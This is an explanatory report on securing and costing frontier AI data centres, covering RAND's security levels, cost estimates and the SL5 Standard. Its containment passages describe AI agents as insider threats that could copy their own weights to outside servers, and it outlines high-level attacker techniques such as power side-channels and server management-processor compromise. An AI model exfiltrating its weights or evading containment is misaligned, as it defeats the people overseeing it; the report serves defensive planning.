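# The cost of building secure data centres for advanced AI

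## What a secure facility for advanced AI is

A secure facility for advanced AI is a data centre protected well enough to keep out capable spies and saboteurs and, in some designs, to contain a misbehaving AI system. Interest in such facilities comes from the value of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Training one of these systems produces a file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A thief would also avoid the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of running the model. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to generate about 750 words with a trained model.

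The US government's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, says there were no established standards as of July 2026.

### Inside a frontier data centre

OpenAI's Stargate Abilene campus in Texas shows how large a data centre for advanced AI can be. In *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on 1 November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that all eight buildings are now running. It estimates that their computers draw 824 megawatts (MW) and match about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common measure of computing power, at a capital cost of about $31 billion. Epoch AI infers much of this from satellite images, permits and company statements. It estimated when the last two buildings started running from the time an earlier building took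 to go from the same stage to operation.

The 824 MW covers only the computers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists the campus's projected capacity as 1.2 gigawatts (GW), and the difference presumably goes to cooling, conversion losses and spare capacity.

The computers stand in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic, and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and large chillers outside the building expel it. Analysts use these chillers to find AI data centres in satellite images, so the location of such a site is unlikely to stay secret.

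Very fast links join the GPUs within a rack, and a wider network joins the racks so that many thousands of chips can train one model together. RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* describes a plan to connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs across all eight Abilene buildings in a single network. Some companies train models across several sites connected by long-distance fibre.

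Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing side of a data centre into four zones. The weights are hard to secure because every zone contains either the weights or a means of reaching them. The storage zone holds the weight files. In the computing zone, chips load the weights into fast memory whenever the model runs. The access zone receives requests and data from outside and returns answers. Administrators work from the management zone, where they can restart or reconfigure any server through a small separate processor on its main board. An intruder who controls that processor operates below the operating system, where most security software cannot reach.

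Two substations, of 200 MW and 1 GW, supply the Abilene site with electricity. Gas turbines on the site add 360 MW. The builder, Crusoe, finished them in January 2026, according to the project tracker Cleanview. AI data centres typically also keep diesel generators for emergencies. In July 2025, around 3,000 construction workers from several organisations were on the Abilene site, and a spy service could gain access by recruiting just one of them.

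### Theft, sabotage and containment

Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, distinguishes three aims that people may have in mind when they want AI data centres to be "safe". She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American laboratories to have the option of the highest level of protection within three years.

Researchers have studied theft in the most detail. The weights of a frontier model take up several terabytes, which helps the defender because large files are slow to move. If the only outgoing line carries one megabit per second, sending a single terabyte takes about three months. Proposed defences therefore include hardware that caps the flow of data out of the room, along with guards, searches for hidden devices and strict limits on who can access the weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly over the cap, which some thought extremely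 useful and nearly free, while others thought it would be ineffective and would cripple legitimate work.

None of this does much to protect research ideas, because a valuable training trick can fit into a few lines of code or a conversation over dinner. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so someone who steals ideas can save years of work. They mostly propose dividing knowledge among staff so that few people hold all of it, which burdens research more than construction.

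Protecting against sabotage requires different features. Guo and Tomlinson describe attacks on power and cooling, tampering with servers' low-level software, and memory exploits on GPUs that degrade a model's accuracy. A single failed machine can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks. A site therefore needs trustworthy suppliers, hardware inspections, spare power and cooling, and frequent backups of work in progress. Thiergart expects the motive for sabotage to grow as rival countries approach the point where AI does most AI research, because losing a few weeks, even to slow, hidden damage, might then decide the race.

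Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or send out, whatever it tries to do. Thiergart and the NIST draft both class AI agents as possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees. Isolated networks and slow outgoing lines serve containment as well as secrecy, because they hinder a model from copying its own weights to an outside server just as they hinder a thief from stealing them. Fences and guards hardly help, since the system is already inside them and staff read its output every day. Thiergart does not believe that any design could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, and sees containment as a way to gain time to find something better.

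Two price quotes for an "SL5" building may cover different protections. RAND's 2024 study covers the theft, copying or imitation of weights, but not sabotage or the protection of research ideas. Thiergart uses the same scale for a programme that also covers sabotage and research ideas.

### Four common protections

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world. It hinders remote theft and sabotage, as well as a model's escape, but it also cuts off paying customers. The protection is incomplete, and RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among 38 ways to steal model weights.

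A SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) is a room or building that meets ICD 705, a US intelligence standard for handling secret information. The standard covers things like walls, doors, alarms and entry, and mainly protects against people who can get close, including staff.

Computers give off faint radio and electrical signals from which an eavesdropper can sometimes recover information. TEMPEST protection uses shielding and power filtering to stop these leaks. It guards only against theft, and RAND's experts differed widely on how feasible such attacks are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list shielding among the measures that need a long lead time, so builders may have to decide on it before that disagreement is resolved.

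Confidential computing is a set of chip features that keep data and weights encrypted except inside the processor, so that even the data centre's operators cannot read them. An existing site can add it by installing new hardware. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was promising, but in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for production use.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of secure AI facilities uses the scale from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each Security Level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to a class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the attacker definitions in full, including the staff, time and money behind a single operation.

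| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guards at the data centre and a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
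| SL4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as interception | A hardware cap on the rate of outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most capable states, top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Weights on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative, and the number of independent security layers doubles at each step, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An organisation can reach SL3 mostly by buying good products and following good practice. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, so companies may have to change how they set up data centres. SL5 adds protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence.

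RAND makes only modest claims for the top two levels. It defines SL4 as a system that "can likely thwart" its attackers, and SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. The experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Any cost estimate for an SL5 building is therefore based on a specification that experts do not agree is sufficient.

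In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) now holds that developers can build SL5 facilities today with proven technology, provided the facilities only run models that are already trained. The design relies on strict partitions and on data diodes, devices that let data pass in one direction only. It also requires fixed software, few connections and restricted entry, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. Training is harder to secure because researchers change the software constantly.

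### Where the leading laboratories stand

AI companies seldom state their security level, so most available estimates come from outsiders. In her talk of 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought the most advanced might be doing some SL4 work and that a few laboratories had much weaker security. The company-by-company review *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reaches similar conclusions. It places OpenAI slightly above SL2, though this is a guess. It describes Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 as credible and xAI's claim that it could keep critical model information from a motivated non-state actor as very implausible.

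A year after Thiergart's talk, the estimates were somewhat higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from about June 2026, places frontier companies broadly at SL3. Anthropic had also adopted a few SL4-type measures. It allowed only approved programs to run and capped outgoing traffic, although it enforced the cap through the network, whereas SL4 would require hardware enforcement.

The same essay lists embarrassing lapses at Anthropic, none of them the work of a state with a billion dollars to spend. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. The month before, mistakes had exposed information about that model, as well as the source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

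Thiergart and the essay both argue for stronger security, and neither cites an independent inspection, so there is reason for some caution about the numbers. If they are roughly right, the laboratories can expect to stop a criminal gang but not a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 such operations a year.

### Three positions

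Researchers and officials disagree about what to build. Some want new high-security data centres for frontier AI, which fits the view in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that a safe future depends on strong security and containment. Others would harden existing data centres and add a few special sites for the most sensitive work. Sceptics hold that a secure building adds too little safety to justify its price, and that nobody should rely on one.

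## What an ordinary frontier data centre costs to build and power

At autumn 2026 prices, a 1 GW data centre full of Nvidia's newest chips costs roughly $40 billion to build. About two thirds of that pays for the computers, which the owner will probably replace within five or six years. Electricity adds about $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion a year, depending mainly on the price per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

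Builders seldom publish itemised costs, so these figures come from outside analysts. The most detailed are from Bernstein, a brokerage that advises investors in chip companies, and Epoch AI. Their totals are similar but measure different things, and Bernstein cut its figure by about $8 billion between June and October.

### The parts of the bill

Bernstein's report of 5 October 2026 estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre using Vera Rubin, Nvidia's current generation, costs $39.5 billion, according to a Chinese summary in Eastmoney's *海外研选* (2026). The gigawatt covers the whole site, and the analysts assume that the racks use 78% of it. At 220 kilowatts each, that is enough for 3,557 racks. The racks cost $7.52 million each, or about $26.8 billion in total, and everything else costs $12.7 billion.

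The table splits up both amounts. For the hardware in the racks, it multiplies Bernstein's price for each part by the number of racks.

| Part | $ billion per GW of site power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | 14.1 | 36% |
| Memory and storage | 6.4 | 16% |
| Networking | 4.2 | 11% |
| Other rack hardware, such as ordinary processors and coolant plates | 2.1 | 5% |
| Land and buildings | 4.5 | 11% |
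| Electrical plant | 3.2 | 8% |
| Cooling plant | 1.8 | 5% |
| Other mechanical and electrical equipment | 3.2 | 8% |
| Total | 39.5 | 100% |

The 72 graphics processors in a rack cost about $55,000 each before memory. Networking spending is split about equally between links inside the rack and links between racks. Bernstein does not price land separately from buildings, but the two together make up only a ninth of the total.

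*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), a news summary of an earlier Bernstein report, lists generators and turbines at about 6% of the total cost, transformers at 5%, and uninterruptible power supplies, which carry the load until the generators start, at 4%. Bernstein's estimate at the time was $35 billion for a site, so this equipment comes to about $5 billion.

Nvidia keeps about 70% of its chip revenue after the direct cost of making the chips, and Bernstein calculated in 2025 that this gross profit made up about 29% of all spending on an AI data centre. Companies that design their own chips save only a modest amount. In the October report, a gigawatt of OpenAI's Jalapeno chips costs $34.6 billion and a gigawatt of Google's costs $39.0 billion. One of Google's systems costs barely a third as much as a Rubin rack, but it draws much less power, so a gigawatt takes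 9,783 of them. Bernstein warns that Google and OpenAI disclose less than Nvidia does and that these two estimates could change substantially.

### Why estimates run from $35 billion to $47 billion

The most widely circulated figure in 2026 was higher, at up to $47 billion per GW for a Vera Rubin data centre. Mujtaba attributes it to Young Liu, the chairman of Foxconn, in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Foxconn is an electronics manufacturer that assembles AI servers, so the figure sounds like inside knowledge.

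The Foxconn figure probably came from Bernstein. According to Bu (2026), in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨*, a report that the brokerage published on 8 June gave 3,557 racks per GW, $9.1 million per rack, a total of about $47 billion and a yearly electricity bill of $1.3 billion. Liu gave the same four numbers in remarks carried by Taiwan's *Commercial Times* on 19 June. *鸿海董事长* (Dong, 2026) adds that Liu was citing data, but does not name the source. The Foxconn figure is therefore weak as an independent estimate, and the gap between it and Bernstein's November 2025 figure of $35 billion most likely reflects two estimates by the same firm.

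Nearly all of that gap comes from the computing hardware in the racks. In 2025 Bernstein put the cost of each rack of Nvidia's GB200 system, part of the previous Blackwell generation, at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for the computing hardware and $2.5 million for the rack's share of the building, power and cooling. At that rate, $35 billion covers about 5,900 racks, with about $20 billion going to hardware and $15 billion to the building, power and cooling. In the June 2026 estimate, the hardware costs $32 billion and the other items still cost $15 billion. The hardware for a Rubin rack costs 2.7 times as much as for a GB200 rack, but a Rubin rack draws more power, so a gigawatt supplies 40% fewer of them.

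Part of the increase comes from the processor, which Bernstein prices at $55,000 for Rubin, compared with just under $30,000 for the GB200. Memory accounts for much of the rest. Rubin needs large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that sits beside the processor, and Bernstein expected its price to reach $53 per gigabyte in 2027. In *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, Zafar contrasts Bernstein's estimate with the bank Morgan Stanley's estimate of $7.8 million per rack, which Bernstein attributed to "stale memory prices". Bernstein allowed $3.2 million per rack for memory and storage, compared with the $2 million implied by older prices. Over a gigawatt, that difference comes to about $4 billion.

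By June, Bernstein had also raised its figure for a Blackwell data centre from $35 billion to about $40.5 billion, so some of the rise was not due to the new generation.

In October the estimate for a Rubin data centre fell again, to $39.5 billion. Bernstein lowered its assumed price for high-bandwidth memory by 36% and its allowance for everything outside the racks from $15 billion to $12.7 billion. It also assumed much less storage inside each rack and left external storage out of the rack price. A working site still needs external storage, so part of the drop reflects a change in what Bernstein counts. On the same basis, a GB200 data centre costs $36.5 billion, only $3 billion less than a Rubin one.

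These figures will probably change again. Bernstein cautions that memory prices are volatile, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for its 2028 financial year. In 2025, Nvidia gave a figure of $50 billion to $60 billion per GW, which Bernstein took to be a forecast for later, more expensive generations. For comparing safeguards, $40 billion per GW is a reasonable round number, with a plausible range of $35 billion to $47 billion.

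Cost per GW is also a poor guide to how much computing a laboratory gets for its money. By Bernstein's figures, a Rubin rack computes 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell rack. A gigawatt powers fewer Rubin racks, but a gigawatt of Rubin still provides about twice as much computing as a gigawatt of Blackwell, at a price 8% higher on the October estimates.

### Computers only, or the whole site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost at $38 billion per GW of power for computers and related IT equipment, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for buildings, land and grid connections. Per gigawatt of whole-site power, the figure is typically about $30 billion, so Epoch AI's estimate is not as close to Bernstein's as it first appears.

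Epoch AI's $30 billion should therefore be compared with Bernstein's $36.5 billion for the GB200, the system on which Epoch AI bases its yearly cost model. Bernstein's estimate is about a fifth higher, partly because it assumes less overhead. Bernstein assumes that the site draws 15% more power than its IT equipment, while Epoch AI plans for 20% more at the large cloud companies and 40% more elsewhere, to cover the hottest days. With less overhead, more computers fit into the same gigawatt, which raises the cost per gigawatt.

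Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), published in November 2025, gave a cost of $44 billion per GW, about $6 billion more than the current figure. Most of that difference comes from a change of unit, not a fall in costs. The older figure was per gigawatt of *server* power, which leaves out some of the other IT equipment, while the current one is per gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI now treats IT power as 1.14 times server power, so $44 billion per GW of server power is equivalent to $38.6 billion per GW of IT power.

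Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site, whatever chips it contains, reasoning that the price of AI chips per watt has stayed nearly flat over time. The $31 billion estimate for Stargate Abilene appears to come from this rule, since 824 MW at $38 billion per GW is $31.3 billion. This is a sensible estimate for such a campus, but it would not reflect any discounts OpenAI's partners negotiated or any overruns they had.

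### What a year costs

Buildings last much longer than processors, so a capital total does not show what a site costs to keep going. Epoch AI has therefore modelled the yearly cost of a typical American site with 1 GW of IT equipment, owned by a large cloud company and run on grid power. It estimates $8.5 million per MW a year, or $8.5 billion a year for the whole site.

The model annualises each capital cost, which means spreading it over the life of the asset and adding a charge for the money tied up. This works like the fixed yearly payment on a loan. If an asset lasts *n* years and money costs *r* a year, the yearly payment is the following fraction of the purchase price:

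r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Epoch AI sets the yearly charge at 0.24 of the upfront cost for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. A 9% cost of capital, for example, would produce these fractions if servers lasted about five and a half years and buildings about 14. The yearly charge on $26 billion of servers is $6.2 billion. Of this, $4.7 billion is the purchase price spread evenly over five and a half years, and the other $1.5 billion is the return that lenders and shareholders expect.

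Applying the two fractions to Epoch AI's capital costs roughly reproduces its total.

| Item | Calculation | $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $26 billion × 0.24 | 6.2 |
| Buildings, plant, land and grid works | $12 billion × 0.13 | 1.6 |
| Electricity | Worked out below | 0.6 |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and water | Remainder | 0.1 |
| Total | | 8.5 |

The last item is a rough remainder. Rounding in the 0.24 alone could shift the server line by more than $0.1 billion, and Epoch AI treats land slightly differently because land does not wear out. Running costs other than electricity are clearly small, though. A staff of 300 at $150,000 each would cost $45 million a year, or about half a percent of the total. Bernstein puts the staff of even the largest data centre at only eight to ten people, which seems too low to cover every shift and trade.

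The assumed life of the servers affects the total most. Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion a year if they last only three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven. At the illustrative 9% rate, the yearly fraction for servers is 0.40 with a three-year life and 0.20 with a seven-year life.

Companies disagree about how long servers remain useful. According to the October Bernstein report, Google writes off its servers over six years, Amazon over five, Meta over four to five and Microsoft over two to six. Processors may last longer than that, but if each new generation doubles the computing done per gigawatt, an owner who is short of power has a strong reason to replace old chips early. A frontier laboratory's costs may therefore be nearer the top of Epoch AI's range than an ordinary cloud company's.

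Bernstein uses a simpler method, dividing the whole $39.5 billion by six years to get depreciation of $6.6 billion a year. This overstates the yearly cost by depreciating the building as fast as the chips, but understates it by leaving out the cost of capital. With Epoch AI's fractions, Bernstein's capital costs come to about $8.1 billion a year. Depreciation figures in news reports are therefore likely to be too low as a measure of what a site must earn.

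Epoch AI adapted its model from an earlier one by Amelia Michael, which estimated the cost of a 100 MW site with older H100 chips at $10.8 million per MW a year. Epoch AI's figure is lower, at $8.5 million, because it reflects newer servers, a larger site and more recent prices. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, apparently the study behind the earlier model, compares a 100 MW site in the United States with one in the United Arab Emirates. It finds that total costs are similar, with cheaper energy in the United States and cheaper construction in the Emirates. The estimates are provisional because nobody had yet built a data centre that large in the Emirates, but they suggest that location alone may change the yearly total less than server life does.

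### The electricity bill

Epoch AI's inputs allow a direct calculation of the yearly electricity bill:

- The IT equipment has a capacity of 1 GW. Cooling and other overhead multiply this by 1.14, so the site could draw 1.14 GW.
- Average use is 71% of capacity, which brings the draw down to 0.81 GW.
- Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the site uses 7.1 billion kWh.
- At 8.34 cents per kWh, the bill is $0.59 billion.

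The price is an average of what industrial customers paid in each state in 2024, weighted towards states with more data centre projects. The 71% is the average of four estimates, and is consistent with the 60–80% Epoch AI gives for the data centres in its database. The overhead factor of 1.14 is an average over the year, so a site's grid connection has to be larger than this implies to meet peak demand in hot weather. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 GW of IT capacity and 20.4 GW of total capacity, about 30% more.

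Liu and Bernstein's bill of $1.3 billion is more than twice Epoch AI's. It assumes that the site draws a full gigawatt every hour of the year at 15 cents per kWh. Most of the difference comes from the electricity price, which is 1.8 times Epoch AI's, and the rest comes from running at full power all year. Bernstein's gigawatt covers the whole site, while Epoch AI's site can draw up to 1.14 GW, so the gap is slightly wider for sites of equal total power, at about 2.5 times.

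Both calculations are correct, but they use different electricity prices. Bernstein chose a fairly high price to show that electricity is a modest expense even at that price. Epoch AI's price seems closer to what a large American site on the grid would have paid in 2024, though it could be too low where electricity prices have risen or where a site generates its own power. Epoch AI's model excludes on-site generation, which Epoch AI expects would increase construction costs. Heavier use would not close the gap between the two estimates, since the bill at Epoch AI's price is still only about $0.8 billion with 40% overhead and 80% average use.

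On Epoch AI's figures, electricity makes up about 7% of the yearly cost. On Bernstein's, it is about 16% of electricity and depreciation combined.

### What moves the total

Because the parts of the bill differ so much in size, equal percentage increases have very different effects. On Epoch AI's figures, each of these changes would add about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total, to a site with 1 GW of computers:

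- a 10% rise in the cost of servers and networking
- a 40% rise in the cost of construction and land
- a doubling of the price of electricity

The cost of a safeguard therefore depends mostly on how it affects the computers. Thicker walls, alarms and shielded rooms add to the construction budget, which is the smaller part of the capital cost and can be spread over more years than the cost of the computers. Security measures that require special chips, slow the chips down or leave them idle affect the larger part, which is also why a year's delay can be so expensive.

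An owner can also afford to pay well above the usual rate for electricity if that makes a site safer or gets it running sooner. But waiting for enough power can delay a project however much the owner is willing to pay.

Computing hardware makes up 58% of the capital cost in Bernstein's 2025 figures, and 68% in Bernstein's figures for June and October 2026 and in Epoch AI's figures. Its share of the yearly cost is higher, about 73% in Epoch AI's model, because servers wear out much sooner than buildings.

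### What the largest companies spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. That would pay for about five Rubin data centres of 1 GW each, although some of the money goes to things other than AI. For the whole year, the companies expect to spend the following amounts:

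| Company | Expected capital spending in 2026, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 |
| Google | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 170 |
| Meta | 135–145 |
| Total | 720–740 |

EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same total. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered data centre capacity late, which suggests that supply, rather than money, limited its spending.

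Much of this spending reaches the chip makers. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, up 110% in a year. Spending on data centre buildings in the United States, excluding servers and racks, is running at a record $85 billion a year, according to Census Bureau figures in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* (Downing, 2026). The comparison is loose because Nvidia sells worldwide and the Census figures cover only American construction, but it is consistent with the cost models on where most of the money goes.

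If security added 10% to the cost of a $40 billion data centre, the extra $4 billion would equal only about two days of the four companies' combined spending in the third quarter. But in June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to pay for more building from savings, borrowing or new investment.

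## The case for building new high-security data centres

Supporters of new high-security data centres for frontier AI argue mainly that work has to start before anyone knows how soon the centres will be needed. They expect AI systems that can do AI research to become some of the most valuable assets in the world, and they expect the best-equipped intelligence agencies to try to steal or sabotage them. Buildings and chips that could withstand such an attack take years to design and make.

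The most ambitious version of this case comes from Gladstone AI, a company that studies the national security risks of AI. Its report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), calls for any government-backed AI project to have a new data centre with security designed in from the start. The report draws on more than 100 interviews with former special forces operators, intelligence officers, data centre builders, researchers at leading laboratories and others.

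The SL5 Task Force works mainly for private laboratories that may one day need to raise their security quickly, and it has published the most detailed design, the SL5 Standard. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes less demanding requirements. Its *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, recommends a standard that would start with current best practice and become stricter in phases.

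### What an attacker would gain

Insiders told Harris and Harris that the leading laboratories plan to build AI agents that can do AI research, use those agents to build better ones, and repeat the process. They said that by February 2025 AI had written as much as half of their laboratory's code.

Anyone who steals the weights of such a system gets an automated research staff. The victim loses its lead in training and may even fall behind, because the thief can add its own discoveries and still has the money it would have spent on training. Harris and Harris note that a victim with more chips could still get more out of the same model.

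Some interviewees expect theft and sabotage to come together. In their scenario, an American laboratory gets close to superintelligence, meaning AI that is significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. China notices, steals what it needs to reproduce the work, and then quietly sabotages the laboratory while Chinese companies complete the work themselves. Several security specialists, including former officers of the US National Security Agency (NSA), considered this the most likely outcome if nothing changed. A building that protected the model weights but left the power and cooling exposed would stop the theft but not the sabotage.

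One objection is that China may soon have equally good models and so have little reason to steal American ones. Thiergart replies that China would still have a motive for sabotage, and that other countries with strong cyber forces would have reasons to attack. Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study, also expects AI models to strengthen attackers with fewer resources. He writes this in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, and now proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

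IAPS thinks that companies, left to themselves, will spend too little on security even though their assets are so valuable, because much of the harm from a breach falls on national security and on competitors. Companies also have little duty to report breaches. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

The evidence for the threat is uneven. Harris and Harris write that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory, but they rely on unnamed sources and redacted many technical passages, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The public cases are more ordinary. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design, which shows weak protection against insiders but did not require a billion-dollar operation. The argument for SL5 therefore depends mostly on a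 forecast that AI will soon do most AI research and that states will respond by assigning their best people.

### Why supporters want to start years ahead

Harris and Harris write that "security can't be bolted on later." An expert who works with the laboratories told them that SL4 measures alone would take at least 18 months to two years and a massive investment. He thought that going from SL4 to SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings, and several specialists in physical and personnel security agreed. A data centre can take well over a year to build, and some protections against signal leaks affect its layout. For example, designers have to keep ventilation ducts away from sensitive equipment and use optical fibre instead of copper cable where they can.

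Chips take longer still, because a chip maker has to include security features before tapeout, when it sends the finished design to the factory. In April 2025, according to Harris and Harris, designers were already finalising the AI chips for 2026 and later without the protections that an SL5 site would need.

Trustworthy parts also take a long time to get. Aspeed, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70% of the management processors on servers' main boards. Harris and Harris regard these processors as an ideal target for Chinese intelligence and want an American alternative, but they expect this to take years. Many transformers and generators also come from China or contain Chinese parts. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports their warning that China could let delivery times lengthen "mysteriously" if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence.

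IAPS also argues that each year without a security standard leaves more sites that somebody will have to upgrade or replace. American operators raised their spending on physical assets by 40% between 2022 and 2024, and they are still building. Including security features in a new design is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, which may be impossible for some features. This is a good reason to change the designs of ordinary data centres, but it does not show that anyone needs a special class of new ones.

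Harris and Harris also weaken the claim that only new buildings are adequate. They write that if the government recognises the need late, it will have no choice but to upgrade key facilities urgently. In April 2025 they thought that the United States might have to break ground on a fully secure gigawatt-scale site within months. More than a year later, outside estimates still placed the leading companies at about SL3, so the scenario in which the government recognises the need late now looks more relevant than it did then.

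Harris and Harris propose building small prototypes before a full-size site. Engineers could build a secure version of a single graphics processor, or of a group of eight with a simulated network, and have professional attackers try to break in. They would then fix the flaws and repeat the exercise at a larger scale. Harris and Harris expect some or all of the prototypes to miss the full standard, and want funders to tolerate failure as venture capitalists do. RAND likewise recommends starting detailed design and prototyping now for SL5 sites that only run finished models.

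Supporters disagree about where to build. Former intelligence and special operations staff told Harris and Harris that the simplest way to prevent eavesdropping was to choose undeveloped land far from cities. Researchers like living in San Francisco, but Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best would move because they see their work as a calling. Thiergart thinks it would be extremely hard to persuade frontier engineers to move to the desert. The Task Force has to design for companies that cannot order their staff to move, which may explain why its standard allows several linked sites.

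Harris and Harris argue that even if the forecast is wrong and superintelligence is decades away, the money would not be wasted, because customers already want more computing than data centres can cheaply supply. They compare the worst case to the dot-com crash, which left behind fibre-optic cables that later carried the modern internet. This argument is persuasive for chips and power plants, which make up most of the cost, but much less so for shielded walls and isolated networks, because few ordinary customers would pay extra for them.

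### An option to reach SL5 within six months

The SL5 Task Force hopes that by 2028 or 2029, a laboratory that decides it needs SL5 will be able to reach it within six months. Its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, gives a range of three to six months and says the aim is to "create the optionality" for laboratories to operate at SL5. The Task Force does not ask them to do so now.

The SL5 Standard is the Task Force's main product so far. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 in March 2026 and updated it in June. The Task Force began in March 2025 and now has about 100 people on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier laboratories, government specialists and staff from companies that rent out data centre space. Security leaders from the industry advise them.

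Version 0.1 covers only the measures that a laboratory must plan years in advance, such as construction, hardware and the ability to vet and monitor staff. Later versions will add the rest, building on the rules that the US Defense Department applies to cloud systems holding secret information. Laboratories would do the slow work early and put off the measures that get in researchers' way. A laboratory could put up a shielded building and use it fairly normally for years, then cut the outside connections and restrict the software when the danger justified it.

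This kind of option delays the disruption more than the expense. A shielded hall takes more than six months to build, so the laboratory has to pay for the hall, and for chips with the right features, before it knows whether it will use them.

Someone also has to choose to use the option in time. If a short setback could decide the race, as Thiergart fears, a laboratory that waited for clear evidence of an attack could easily act too late. The Task Force leaves the decision to the laboratories, which will probably wait too long if IAPS is right that companies underinvest in security because others bear much of the harm.

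### The building, from the outside in

The standard follows RAND in defining an SL5 attacker as one with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion for a single operation. That budget is about a fortieth of the cost of a 1 GW data centre, so a hostile state could easily decide that an attack is worth the money. Such an attacker can recruit insiders, tamper with equipment before delivery, and use techniques years ahead of published research. The standard therefore assumes that some defences will fail and adds others as backup.

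Fences, building checks and controlled grounds form the outer layers. The standard calls the secured areas inside them Red Zones. Any computer with network access to protected information must be in a Red Zone. Black Zones are unsecured areas with no network path to that information. The same building can contain both, so a company could keep its reception area, ordinary offices and less sensitive servers outside the expensive Red Zones.

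A Red Zone follows the American construction rules for SCIFs. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, which makes it hard to break in unnoticed or slip a listening device through. The barrier also has to muffle sound to keep conversations from being overheard. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a ten-minute conversation could convey an idea that makes training ten times more efficient.

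The standard bans windows because an outsider could watch screens or pick up signals through them. If a safety code requires a window, it must not open and must have radio and optical shielding. Pipes, cables and air ducts must not weaken the barrier where they pass through it. Meeting this requirement is harder in an AI data centre than in an office, because the cooling system has to carry far more heat out of the room.

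The whole Red Zone needs TEMPEST protection, which includes radio shielding and dedicated power-filtering equipment. The power equipment is needed because an eavesdropper can learn something about a computation from the power it draws. Harris and Harris watched a live demonstration in which an attacker worked out the structure of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption alone. Stealing a frontier model's weights this way would be far harder, though they consider it plausible under certain conditions. The passage supporting that view is redacted.

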